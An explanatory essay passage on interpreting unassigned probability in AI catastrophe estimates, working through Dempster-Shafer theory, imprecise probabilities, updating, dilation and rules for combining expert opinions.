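### The chance that the speaker's model is wrong

A speaker might be fairly happy with their picture of how AI will develop, but think there is a 30% chance it is badly mistaken. This is different from expecting an unlisted outcome, because AI could take over even if the speaker's reasoning about it was wrong. Some of this 30% may therefore belong to takeover, misuse or fine.

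Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this kind of doubt. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. An expert's report can give only this figure, because the report can't fully allow for the chance that its own argument is flawed. To get P(X), the overall probability of catastrophe, readers also have to estimate how likely the argument is to be sound and how likely catastrophe is if it isn't.

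In the paper's main example, a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks solid, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the probability of catastrophe, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe happened, the most likely explanation by far would be that the report's argument was flawed.

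A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and retraction catches only the most visible errors. They divide the ways an argument can fail into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model built from it, and mistakes in calculation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a mistake of the third kind, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Forecasts about AI usually involve little calculation, so most of the doubt is about the theory and the model. A speaker who was 90% confident in the theory, 80% confident in the model if the theory was adequate, and 97% confident in the arithmetic would put P(A) at 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.97, or about 70%.

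#### A worked case

With P(A) at 70%, the remaining 30% matches the illustrative speaker's unassigned share. The speaker gives catastrophe 25/70 = 35.7% on the assumption that their reasoning is sound. Let r be the probability of catastrophe if their reasoning is unsound. Then

P(catastrophe) = 0.357 × 0.70 + r × 0.30 = 0.25 + 0.30r.

So the formula still requires a judgment about the 30%. If r is 10%, the total is 28%, and if r is 90%, it is 52%. Knight's businessman multiplies his best estimate by his confidence in it, which gives only the first term of the formula. That product is the probability that the event happens *and* his reasoning is sound, which is lower than the probability of the event unless r is zero.

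Choosing a value for r is hard. The speaker could use what they would believe if they had never heard their own argument, or they could look for a second argument. If two arguments each have a 30% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 9%. But arguments about AI often share assumptions, so a second one may reduce the doubt by much less.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a reason to put a number on r anyway. It compares AI with the *Challenger* shuttle, whose engineers warned of disaster before the launch without large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to extract rough, disputed probabilities from expert judgment, and they can't avoid this when doing nothing is one of the options. This shows that a rough r can be useful, but it doesn't show that every speaker has one to give.

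The same source points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues developed the formula for very small risks, and note that a slight doubt about the argument might change a larger estimate, such as 10%, only to 10.001%. The illustrative speaker has a much larger doubt, a 30% chance that their reasoning is wrong. They put catastrophe at 35.7% if it is sound, so the overall figure could be anywhere from 25% to 55%, depending on r.

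#### When doubt makes the outlook better

Allowing for error raises very low estimates of catastrophe, because nearly any value of P(X | not A) will be higher than one in a billion. It lowers very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, though people often assume that it must make a catastrophe look more likely.

Consider a pessimist whose argument, if sound, makes catastrophe 95% likely. They are 90% sure of the argument, and think catastrophe would be 30% likely if it were wrong. Their overall figure is

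0.95 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 88.5%.

That leaves 11.5% for fine. Of this, 4.5 points come from futures in which the pessimist was right about AI and things went well anyway, and 7 points from futures in which they were wrong. Some people who expect doom similarly say that in most of the futures where humanity survives, they were deeply confused about something. They find those futures hard to plan for because they don't know what they would be confused about.

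This pessimist thinks 70% of the probability set aside for model error belongs under "fine". A listener who counted all of it as extra danger would misunderstand the pessimist's view of that 70%.

### Missing evidence

Nobody has observed what AI systems do when they are capable of taking over the world. A speaker might base 70% of their estimate on what people have learned from weaker systems, and leave 30% unassigned for what people could learn only from stronger ones.

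Missing evidence doesn't by itself stop anyone from giving a probability. Without a test that would show whether the most powerful AI systems could be trusted, a speaker might still put takeover at 40% if the systems failed such a test and 10% if they passed. If the speaker thought both results equally likely, their probability of takeover before the test would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, with no share left unassigned. The share stays unassigned only if the speaker has no view about how the test would turn out. In Knight's urn example, a man who doesn't know the mix of two colors treats them as equally likely when he has to bet. Someone who leaves probability unassigned for lack of evidence doesn't make that assumption.

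This reading is easy to confuse with doubt about a model, since people mostly doubt their models because they lack evidence. A listener can distinguish the two by asking what would probably happen if the model were wrong. The answer "It would probably be fine" gives at least a rough value for P(X | not A), while "I have no idea" gives the listener no basis for dividing the 30% among outcomes. The formal theory that uses Belief and Plausibility treats the unassigned share in much the same way, as a share of the evidence that doesn't favor any one outcome.

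### A refusal to narrow a range

A speaker may also find several complete sets of probabilities reasonable and see no grounds for choosing between them. In one set, the whole 30% might go to takeover, in another it might go to fine, and in others it might be divided. In the illustrative estimate, takeover then ranges from 15% to 45%, misuse from 10% to 40% and fine from 45% to 75%. The outcomes can't all be at the top of their ranges together, because the 30% can be assigned only once. Catastrophe as a whole ranges from 25% to 55%.

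Such a speaker doesn't regard the midpoint, 40%, as their best guess. If they did, they would have a single probability, and the range would only show how unsure they were of it. That roughly describes Christiano, whose answers vary from day to day. *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* notes that most Bayesians would want a person to start from one coherent set of probabilities, so a speaker who starts with many sets departs from the usual rules.

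Separate ranges for each outcome can also give more information than a single unassigned share. Someone might be quite sure that the probability of misuse is between 10% and 12%, but put takeover anywhere from 15% to 45%. Reporting this as "30% unassigned" would suggest that they were as unsure about misuse as about takeover.

### Which readings give ordinary probabilities?

If the unassigned share stands for an unlisted or undecided outcome, that outcome can be a fourth line in the estimate, which then becomes an ordinary four-way forecast. Someone who shares Shimony's reservations might refuse to assign a probability to the unlisted outcome, but a speaker who has said "30%" in this sense has already assigned one.

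If the unassigned 30% stands for doubt about the speaker's model, the speaker must also estimate the probabilities if that model is wrong. Suppose they are 10% for takeover, 10% for misuse and 80% for fine. Dividing the 30% in those proportions adds 3 points to takeover, 3 to misuse and 24 to fine, so the estimate becomes takeover 18%, misuse 13% and fine 69%.

With missing evidence or a range, the speaker has no such proportions to offer, and anyone who wants a single figure has to bring in an assumption from outside. Several look natural, and they disagree:

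- Dividing the 30% equally among takeover, misuse and fine gives catastrophe 45%.
- Dividing it equally between catastrophe and fine gives catastrophe 40%.
- Dividing it in proportion to the shares already assigned gives catastrophe about 36%.

The first two treat the outcomes equally and differ only in whether they count takeover and misuse separately. The speaker has said nothing that favors either way of counting.

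## How does the arithmetic work when some probability is unassigned?

A person can calculate with the unassigned 30% without first dividing it among the outcomes. The best-known method is Dempster-Shafer theory, which grew out of Arthur Dempster's work on statistics in the 1960s and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer. Ordinary probability divides all of a person's confidence among single outcomes, but Dempster-Shafer theory also allows them to assign some of it to a set of outcomes, such as "takeover or misuse" or the whole list, without favoring any member.

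### A die with three hidden sides

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, introduces the theory with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides. One has a star on it and two are blank. Someone is about to roll the die and asks you about a star. There are three reasonable answers, depending on the question:

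- How confident can you be that a star will come up? You know of one star on six sides, so 1/6.
- How plausible is a star? Only two sides certainly have no star, so 4/6.
- How probable is a star? One in three of the sides you have seen has a star, so you might guess 1/3.

You get these answers from the theory by sorting the sides by what you know about them. The chance of rolling the known star is 1/6, a known blank 2/6, and a hidden side 3/6. The 3/6 goes to the set {star, blank}, because all you know about a hidden side is that it is a star or a blank.

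All three figures are ordinary probabilities of rolling certain sides, but you wanted to know about the symbols. Cuzzolin describes the theory generally as using probabilities for one question to form degrees of belief about another. This is why an unassigned share can count toward the 100% total without being an outcome itself. For the die, it is the probability of rolling a side you haven't seen.

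The speaker in the illustrative estimate has no sides to count. The theory lets them calculate consistently with 30% once they have chosen it, but they still need a reason for choosing it.

### Mass, Belief and Plausibility

The share that a person gives to a set of outcomes is called its mass, written m. The masses of all the sets add up to 1, and the empty set gets none. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, a review of the theory, defines two figures for any claim A:

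Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that lies wholly inside A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that has at least one outcome in common with A = 1 − Bel(not A)

Belief, or Bel, is the total mass that guarantees the claim. Plausibility, or Pl, is the total mass compatible with it. For the die, only the mass on {star} guarantees a star, so Bel(star) = 1/6. The mass on {star, blank} is also compatible with a star, so Pl(star) = 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6.

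If all the mass is on single outcomes, Belief and Plausibility are equal and the result is an ordinary probability. The theory represents complete ignorance by putting all the mass on the whole list of outcomes, which gives every claim that could be either true or false a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1.

Lohn also uses Shafer's example about witnesses. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This puts 80% on Mustard's guilt. The other 20% goes to the whole list of suspects, because an unreliable witness can still be right by accident. Belief in Mustard's guilt is 80% and its Plausibility is 100%. Belief in his innocence is zero, since nobody has offered evidence for it.

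### Bounds for the illustrative estimate

The illustrative speaker has put 15% on {takeover}, 10% on {misuse}, 45% on {fine} and 30% on {takeover, misuse, fine}. The definitions reproduce the ranges given earlier and add one for "no takeover":

| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 15% | 45% |
| Misuse | 10% | 40% |
| Fine | 45% | 75% |
| Catastrophe (takeover or misuse) | 25% | 55% |
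| No takeover | 55% | 85% |

The Plausibilities of takeover and misuse add up to 85%, but catastrophe has a Plausibility of only 55%. The unassigned 30% is compatible with both takeover and misuse, so adding the two figures counts it twice. Belief in takeover and Belief in no takeover add up to only 70%, because the unassigned 30% counts toward neither.

In a betting interpretation that Cuzzolin describes, Belief is the highest price at which a person would buy a bet, and Plausibility is the lowest price at which they would sell it. The illustrative speaker would pay up to $15 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a takeover, but would sell one only for $45 or more. They would refuse to trade at any price in between.

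These prices protect the speaker from the certain loss described earlier. An opponent who buys a ticket on each outcome pays $45 + $40 + $75 = $160 and collects $100, while one who sells the speaker all three receives $70 and pays out $100.

#### Giving mass to part of the list

A speaker may know something about the 30% but not enough to divide it fully. Suppose they think 10 points of it belong to some kind of catastrophe but can't decide between takeover and misuse. They can put 10% on {takeover, misuse} and leave 20% on the full set of three outcomes. Takeover still runs from 15% to 45% and misuse from 10% to 40%, but catastrophe now runs from 35% to 55% and fine from 45% to 65%. Someone who heard only "30% unassigned" would put the lower bound for catastrophe at 25%, ten points too low.

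### Two experts with the same probability

For questions with only two answers, Lohn writes an expert's opinion as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is their certainty that there won't, and I is their ignorance. The three add up to 1. If a star counts as the catastrophe, the triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The illustrative estimate becomes [0.25, 0.45, 0.30].

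To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn divides C by C + N. He then compares two experts:

- [0.25, 0.75, 0] gives 0.25/1 = 25%.
- [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives 0.001/0.004 = 25%.

For the expert with no ignorance, the Belief and Plausibility of catastrophe are both 25%. For the other expert, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. A government that heard "25%" from both would not know that the first has strong grounds for thinking catastrophe probably won't happen, while the second has hardly any grounds for an opinion.

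Lohn applies the same arithmetic to a study of two groups who disagreed about AI risk. The "concerned" group put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. Yet both groups could have the same Belief in extinction, 0.05%, if the skeptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about how much evidence there was against extinction.

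This is possible but probably didn't happen. The concerned group would have to think they were 99.8% ignorant, and nobody had asked either group for such a figure. Lohn expects their Beliefs to differ. The concerned group were influenced by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the skeptics were influenced by how slowly most sweeping changes happen.

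### The same bounds from a set of probabilities

People can get the bounds in the table without using mass at all. Imagine a speaker who says "70% this model, 30% any distribution at all". Statisticians call this a contamination model. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, define it as the set of all probabilities of the form

(1 − ε) P(A) + ε R(A),

where P is the probability from the speaker's model, ε is the fixed share they give to contamination, and R may be any probability distribution whatever.

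The illustrative speaker's model gives takeover 21.4%, misuse 14.3% and fine 64.3%, and ε is 0.30. The most extreme choices of R put everything on one outcome:

| R puts everything on | Takeover | Misuse | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Misuse | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| Fine | 15% | 10% | 75% |

Every other choice of R gives a mixture of these three rows. The lowest figure in each column is that outcome's Belief, and the highest is its Plausibility.

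Denœux explains why the two methods agree. Distributing each mass among the members of its set in every possible way produces a collection of ordinary probability distributions. A claim's Belief is its lowest probability across these distributions, and its Plausibility is its highest.

#### When the ranges have different widths

Chau and colleagues show that in a contamination model, the gap between the lowest and highest probability is ε for every claim that is neither certain nor impossible.

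The speaker in the earlier example, who puts takeover between 15% and 45% but misuse between 10% and 12%, therefore needs more than one unassigned share. They could keep 15% on takeover, 10% on misuse and 45% on fine, put 28% on {takeover, fine}, and leave 2% on the whole list. The Plausibility of misuse is then 10% + 2% = 12%, and the Plausibility of takeover is 15% + 28% + 2% = 45%.

Chau and colleagues also prove that the gap for any claim can't be larger than 1 minus the sum of the lowest probabilities of each outcome. Here that limit is 1 − (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.45) = 0.30. So if this speaker reports only four figures, "30% unassigned" exaggerates their ignorance about misuse but doesn't understate their ignorance about any claim.

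### Where the two approaches differ

A set of probabilities can contain information that bounds leave out. Suppose the illustrative speaker is also sure that takeover is at least as likely as misuse. They then remove from their set every probability that makes misuse more likely than takeover. Takeover still runs from 15% to 45% and fine from 45% to 75%, but misuse now runs only from 10% to 27.5%.

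These new bounds alone are not enough to recover the rule. For example, a split of 20% takeover, 27% misuse and 53% fine fits all the bounds but breaks the rule by making misuse more likely than takeover. More generally, Cuzzolin notes that bounds on events cannot describe every set of probabilities.

#### Aaronson's case for sets

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson prefers sets of probabilities. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on physics and free will, he argues that the sets should be convex, meaning that if two probabilities are in a set, so is every mixture of them.

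His example is an event whose probability might be exactly 10%, or between 20% and 30%, or between 40% and 50%. He would replace this list with a single range from 10% to 50%. If a person has no idea which of two processes will produce an event, the choice between them might be random, with any odds. The event's probability could then be anywhere between the probabilities the two processes would give it.

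If someone is torn between two theories, one giving a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other 90%, the bounds are 10% and 90%. Including 50% doesn't change them, even though neither theory supports that figure.

Aaronson also shows how to simplify layers of uncertainty. Suppose a fair coin decides between two sources of danger. The chance of catastrophe is either 10% or 30% from the first and either 50% or 90% from the second, and nobody can say which figure is right for either source. Averaging each of the four possible pairs gives 30%, 50%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance of catastrophe is a range from 30% to 60%.

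The same method helps a speaker who can't defend an unassigned share of 30% over any other share from 20% to 40%. If the same model is behind the rest, they can combine the sets for all these shares. The set for 40% contains the others, so the speaker can report a wider range for the probability of catastrophe, from 0.60 × 35.7% = 21.4% to 21.4% + 40% = 61.4%.

Aaronson's claim that two different convex sets must always allow different probabilities for some event is true for two outcomes but not for three. For example, requiring takeover to be at least as likely as misuse gives a smaller set than the bounds alone, but both sets allow exactly the same probabilities for every event.

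#### Is there a probability inside the range?

People also disagree about what Belief is. *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (2013) distinguishes the view that it is a generalized probability, such as the lowest value in a set of probabilities, from the view that it is a way of representing evidence.

Philippe Smets developed a version of the theory that separates it from probability. In *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013), Belief is a single number that measures how strongly a person believes something, and it is not a lower bound because there is no underlying probability. If the illustrative speaker agreed with Smets, it would be a mistake to ask them where between 15% and 45% the probability of takeover lies.

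This difference doesn't affect the bounds in the table. But Denœux notes that the two approaches use different rules for updating on new information, so two speakers who start with the same bounds may end up with different ones.

### Turning the split back into one number

Sometimes a person needs a single probability, perhaps to compare their view with someone else's p(doom). Two of the methods mentioned earlier are common.

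Dividing the unassigned share in proportion to the other shares is the same as dropping it and rescaling the rest, which gives catastrophe 25/70 = 35.7%. Cuzzolin lists a version of this called the relative belief of singletons (sets with one member). The other method divides each mass equally among the members of its set. Smets called the result the pignistic probability, from the Latin for a bet. With three outcomes, takeover becomes 25%, misuse 20% and fine 55%, so catastrophe is 45%.

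#### Sharing equally depends on the list

If catastrophe is counted as a single outcome, equal sharing gives 40% instead. Denœux uses an investment example to show how strange this dependence can be. An investor knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur, so they treat them as equally likely and compare the stocks by average payoff. They choose a stock that averages 41 over one that averages 40.3.

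If we divide the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, the payoffs are the same in both halves, but the investor now averages over four scenarios. The first stock's average falls to 36.25 and the second's rises to 42.5, so the investor switches to preferring the second. If they later learn that there is no life on Mars, they switch back to the first.

The same thing happens to the estimate:

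| Outcomes on the list | Catastrophe after equal sharing |
|---|---|
| Takeover, misuse, fine | 45% |
| Catastrophe, fine | 40% |
| Takeover, misuse, fine with life on Mars, fine without it | 40% |
| Sudden takeover, gradual takeover, misuse, fine | 47.5% |

A person could bring the probability of catastrophe as close to 25% as they liked by dividing "fine" into enough versions. Dividing takeover instead would bring it toward 55%.

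Smets knew about this problem. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) stresses that a person must first choose the right "betting frame", the list of outcomes they are betting on. A government deciding whether to prepare for a catastrophe of any kind might list two outcomes, and one choosing between defenses against takeover and misuse might list three. This settles which list to use for each decision, but the same speaker would then give catastrophe 40% for the first decision and 45% for the second, without having learned anything in between.

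#### Rescaling has a different weakness

Rescaling gives a 35.7% chance of catastrophe for all four lists in the table, as long as the speaker drops only the probability assigned to the whole list. A stricter rule that drops all probability not assigned to a single outcome can give a badly wrong answer. If a list splits "fine" into fine with life on Mars and fine without it, and the speaker has no opinion about Mars, their 45% for fine is assigned to the two outcomes together. The stricter rule drops this 45% along with the unassigned 30%. Only takeover and misuse remain, so the chance of catastrophe becomes 100%.

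Smets had a more general reason to prefer equal sharing. He argued that averaging two opinions and then converting the result should give the same answer as converting each opinion and then averaging. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two experts advises a minister. One expert's triplet is [0.2, 0, 0.8] and the other's is [0, 1, 0].

- With equal sharing, the experts' probabilities of catastrophe are 60% and 0%, which average 30%. Averaging the triplets first gives [0.1, 0.5, 0.4], which also converts to 30%.
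- With rescaling, the experts' probabilities are 100% and 0%, which average 50%. The averaged triplet converts to 0.1/0.6 = 16.7%.

According to Denœux, Smets proved that equal sharing is the only conversion that passes this test. This is a good argument for equal sharing once the list is fixed, but it doesn't help in choosing the list.

*The intersection probability* (2022) describes a third method, which divides all the unassigned probability in proportion to the gap between each outcome's Belief and its Plausibility. In the illustrative estimate, all three gaps are 30 points, so the result is the same as with equal sharing. For the speaker who puts misuse between 10% and 12%, misuse gets only about 1 of the 30 points, and catastrophe comes to 40.5%, compared with 40.3% under equal sharing.

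### Is ignorance a uniform prior?

Lohn gives the formula C/(C + N) in a footnote and adds that, from a Bayesian perspective, ignorance is "effectively a uniform prior (i.e., 0.5)". A uniform prior treats the possible answers as equally likely before any evidence comes in. The natural way to apply this to a triplet is to give half of the ignorance to each side, so that the probability of catastrophe is C + I/2. The two formulas usually disagree:

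| Triplet | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|
| The die, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| The illustrative estimate, [0.25, 0.45, 0.30] | 35.7% | 40% |
| The expert with no ignorance, [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% |
| The very ignorant expert, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 49.9% |
| Mrs. Peacock's accusation, [0.8, 0, 0.2] | 100% | 90% |

They agree only when there is no ignorance or when C and N are equal. The last row is awkward for C/(C + N), because the formula turns the word of one witness who is 80% reliable into certainty of guilt. Lohn holds that the probability in that example is above 80%, with no basis for determining how far above.

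For the die, each formula amounts to a guess about the hidden sides. C/(C + N) assumes that one in three of them has a star, the same proportion as among the sides you have seen. C + I/2 assumes that each hidden side is equally likely to have a star or be blank. The first guess would be reasonable if someone had picked the visible sides at random. It is harder to defend for AI, where people have learned mostly from weaker systems and the unanswered questions are about stronger ones.

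A uniform prior leads to equal sharing in a more formal way too. Cuzzolin reports a result by Audun Jøsang, which applies when all the mass is on single outcomes or on the whole list, as it is in the illustrative estimate. It links such masses to Dirichlet distributions, which statisticians use to estimate proportions from counts. Suppose a person starts with one imaginary case of each outcome, which is a uniform prior. They then gather evidence worth seven real cases: 1.5 of takeover, 1 of misuse and 4.5 of fine. (Nobody has seen a real AI takeover, so "worth" is doing a lot of work here.)

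Of the ten cases in all, the real ones make up 15% for takeover, 10% for misuse and 45% for fine. The three imaginary ones, one for each outcome, make up the unassigned 30%. Counting both kinds, the probability of takeover is 2.5/10 = 25%, of misuse 2/10 = 20%, and of fine 5.5/10 = 55%. Sharing the unassigned 30% equally among the three outcomes gives the same figures.

Lohn's remark can be made to fit his formula if we treat C and N as the strength of the evidence on each side. A person who starts with even odds and multiplies them by the ratio of 0.001 to 0.003 gets odds of one to three, or a probability of 25%. But this calculation leaves out the 0.996, so an expert with almost no evidence moves as far from 50% as one with a great deal of evidence in the same ratio.

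Lohn's comparison of the two experts therefore depends on his formula. With a true uniform prior, their probabilities would be 25% and 49.9%, and a government could tell them apart. His broader point still holds, because other pairs of experts would get the same probability. For example, an expert with the triplet [0, 0.5, 0.5] has no evidence for catastrophe, but splitting the unassigned share equally also gives them 25%.

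## How does the unassigned share change with new evidence and when experts are combined?

An unassigned share stands for what a speaker doesn't know, so learning something relevant should usually reduce it. For example, the die with three hidden sides had the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. If someone shows you one of the hidden sides, the triplet becomes [2/6, 2/6, 2/6] if that side has a star and [1/6, 3/6, 2/6] if it is blank. The unassigned share falls from 3/6 to 2/6 either way.

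Learning can also increase the unassigned share. If you notice a sticker covering one of the "blank" sides, you no longer know what is on that side, so the triplet becomes [1/6, 1/6, 4/6]. Similarly, a speaker who finds a mistake in the argument behind their 45% for fine should move some of that 45% back into the unassigned share.

Evidence favors an outcome only if it was more likely under that outcome than under the others. If an analyst thinks record spending on data centers is equally likely before a takeover, a misuse catastrophe or a good future, news of such spending should not change any of their four figures.

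A speaker who treats the 30% as a range of probabilities has to update every probability in the range. Suppose an event occurs that is three times as likely if a takeover is coming as if one isn't. The odds of takeover triple, so the bottom of the illustrative range rises from 15% to 34.6% and the top from 45% to 71.1%. The range widens from 30 points to 36.4, even though the odds tripled at every point in it. If the event had instead been three times as likely without a takeover coming, the range would have become 5.6% to 21.4%, a width of 15.9 points.

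### Inertia

Someone who starts with a range from 0% to 100% may never be able to narrow it. Philosophers call this inertia.

Suppose an AI system is either safe or dangerous, and an engineer has no idea which, so their set of probabilities for danger contains every value strictly between 0% and 100%. A test raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by nine. A person who started at 50% would move to 90%.

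Ten alarms from independent tests multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion, which raises a starting probability of one in a trillion to only 0.35%. The engineer's set contains even lower starting probabilities, so however many alarms there are, some probability in the set stays close to zero and the range is still 0% to 100%.

The engineer can avoid this problem by leaving out the extremes. If the range runs from 1% to 99%, three alarms narrow it to between 88% and nearly 100%. But the engineer, who claimed to know nothing, then needs a reason to start at 1% rather than one in a million.

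Dempster-Shafer theory avoids this inertia when the evidence comes with a mass of its own. For example, Mrs. Peacock's accusation moves a jury from complete ignorance to 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt. The illustrative speaker is also fairly safe from inertia, because their range for takeover starts at 15%.

### Dilation

A new observation can also turn a precise probability into a range. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analyzed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. In the cases that trouble people most, the range widens whatever is observed.

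The philosopher Roger White gave an example in 2010 that can be adapted to the illustrative estimate. An oracle knows whether there will be an AI catastrophe. She paints over both faces of a fair coin, then writes the true answer on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. You toss the coin and it shows "catastrophe".

Before you looked, the probability of heads was exactly 50%. Now that the coin shows "catastrophe", you know it landed heads if there will be a catastrophe and tails if there won't, so the two probabilities must be equal. You learned nothing about AI from the toss, because "catastrophe" had an even chance of coming up whatever the truth was. The probability of catastrophe therefore still ranges from 25% to 55%, and the probability of heads now has the same range. If the coin had shown "no catastrophe", the probability of heads would have ranged from 45% to 75%. You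 could have predicted before the toss that your exact 50% would become a range either way.

In White's own version, you know nothing about the question on the coin, and your probability for heads goes from 50% to a range from 0% to 100%. He uses this to argue against ranges. A defender of ranges can reply that each probability in the set was updated by the ordinary rules, and that whether the coin landed heads now depends on a question you know little about.

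Dilation can happen without an oracle. Suppose an engineer is exactly 50% sure that an AI system is safe, and asks the system whether it is. The engineer has no idea how often such systems answer truthfully, except that the rate is the same for safe and dangerous ones. If the system answers "safe", the probability that it is safe equals that unknown rate, so the answer replaces a usable probability of 50% with a range from 0% to 100%.

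### Combining two experts

Analysts often learn about AI risk from experts, who may be unsure in different ways. Lohn imagines expert A, who is 15% confident in a catastrophe, and expert B, who is 20% confident. Before combining their opinions, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remainder is ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Each expert has some reason to expect a catastrophe and none to rule it out. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the other 0.32 is belief in catastrophe, which is higher than either expert's own figure. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 1.

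If the remainder is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying them gives:

- both expect catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both expect no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule drops the conflict of 0.29 and divides the remaining shares by 1 − 0.29 so that they total 1 again. Yager's rule adds the conflict to the unassigned share, on the view that contradiction between experts is a reason to be less sure.

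Lohn also tries an intermediate option, treating each expert as only 30% reliable. The triplets then become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| What the remainder means | Rule | Combined triplet | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] | 3% | 32% |
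| Mostly ignorance | Dempster | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | 7.8% | 58% |
| Mostly ignorance | Yager | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] | 7.6% | 59% |

The choice of combination rule matters little when both experts admit to a lot of ignorance, because their estimates then conflict little. The meaning of the remainder matters far more, since the same 15% and 20% can produce a Belief of 32% or 3% depending on how it is interpreted.

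Two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% combine to 4.2%, which is lower than either, because, as Lohn explains, both experts are providing independent evidence against catastrophe. The result matches Bayes' theorem only if both experts started at 50% and the evidence lowered their estimates. If they had both started at 1% and each had found separate evidence that raised their figure, Bayes' theorem would combine 15% and 20% into 81%. An analyst who knows only the two final figures can't tell which calculation is right.

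#### Zadeh's counterexample

Lotfi Zadeh showed that Dempster's rule can give absurd results when experts disagree strongly. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis that both allow, and the product of their estimates for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales the remaining 0.0001 to 1. The combined estimate is therefore 100% for a brain tumor, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

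Suppose one expert gives 99% to takeover, another gives 99% to fine, and each puts the remaining 1% on misuse. Dempster's rule then makes misuse certain, while Yager's rule gives misuse 0.01% and leaves 99.99% unassigned. Yager's result is much more sensible, though it discards the fact that each expert had a strong opinion.

Zadeh's absurd result depends on the doctors leaving nothing unassigned. If each gives 98% to their favorite diagnosis, 1% to the tumor and leaves 1% unassigned, Dempster's rule gives meningitis 49%, concussion 49%, the tumor 1.5% and leaves 0.5% unassigned. Experts therefore have a practical reason to keep even a very small share unassigned.

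Dempster's rule also gives a strange answer for the oracle's coin. When it shows "catastrophe", the rule makes the probability of heads and the probability of catastrophe both exactly 42.3%. There is no dilation, but the toss of a fair coin has removed the entire 30% that the speaker left unassigned out of ignorance about AI.

#### Experts who share their evidence

Dempster's and Yager's rules both assume that the experts' evidence is independent. Suppose an analyst hears the illustrative estimate, [0.25, 0.45, 0.30], from two people and doesn't realize that one copied it from the other. Dempster's rule gives [0.274, 0.610, 0.116], so the unassigned share falls from 30% to less than 12% even though the copied estimate added no evidence.

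Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same articles and drawn different conclusions. For two equally weighted experts, the analyst multiplies their figures for each part of the triplet, takes the square root of each product and rescales the results to add up to 1. Combining two identical opinions leaves the triplet unchanged. Lohn's experts at 30% reliability combine to [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], so their ignorance stays at 70% instead of falling to about 50%.

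This method has an advantage that statisticians call external Bayesianity. If all the experts learn the same new fact, the answer is the same whether they update before the analyst pools their probabilities or the analyst updates afterward. Lohn uses the term to mean that the order in which an analyst combines experts doesn't matter, which seems to be a slip. If an analyst pools A with B equally, and then pools the result equally with C, C gets half of the total weight.

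Logarithmic pooling gives zero to any category that either expert sets to zero, which can distort the result. Suppose expert A assigns 15% to catastrophe and leaves the other 85% unassigned, [0.15, 0, 0.85], while expert B assigns 20% to catastrophe and 80% to no catastrophe, [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Only catastrophe is above zero in both triplets, so the pooled result is a 100% certainty of catastrophe. An analyst should check for zeros before using the method on triplets.

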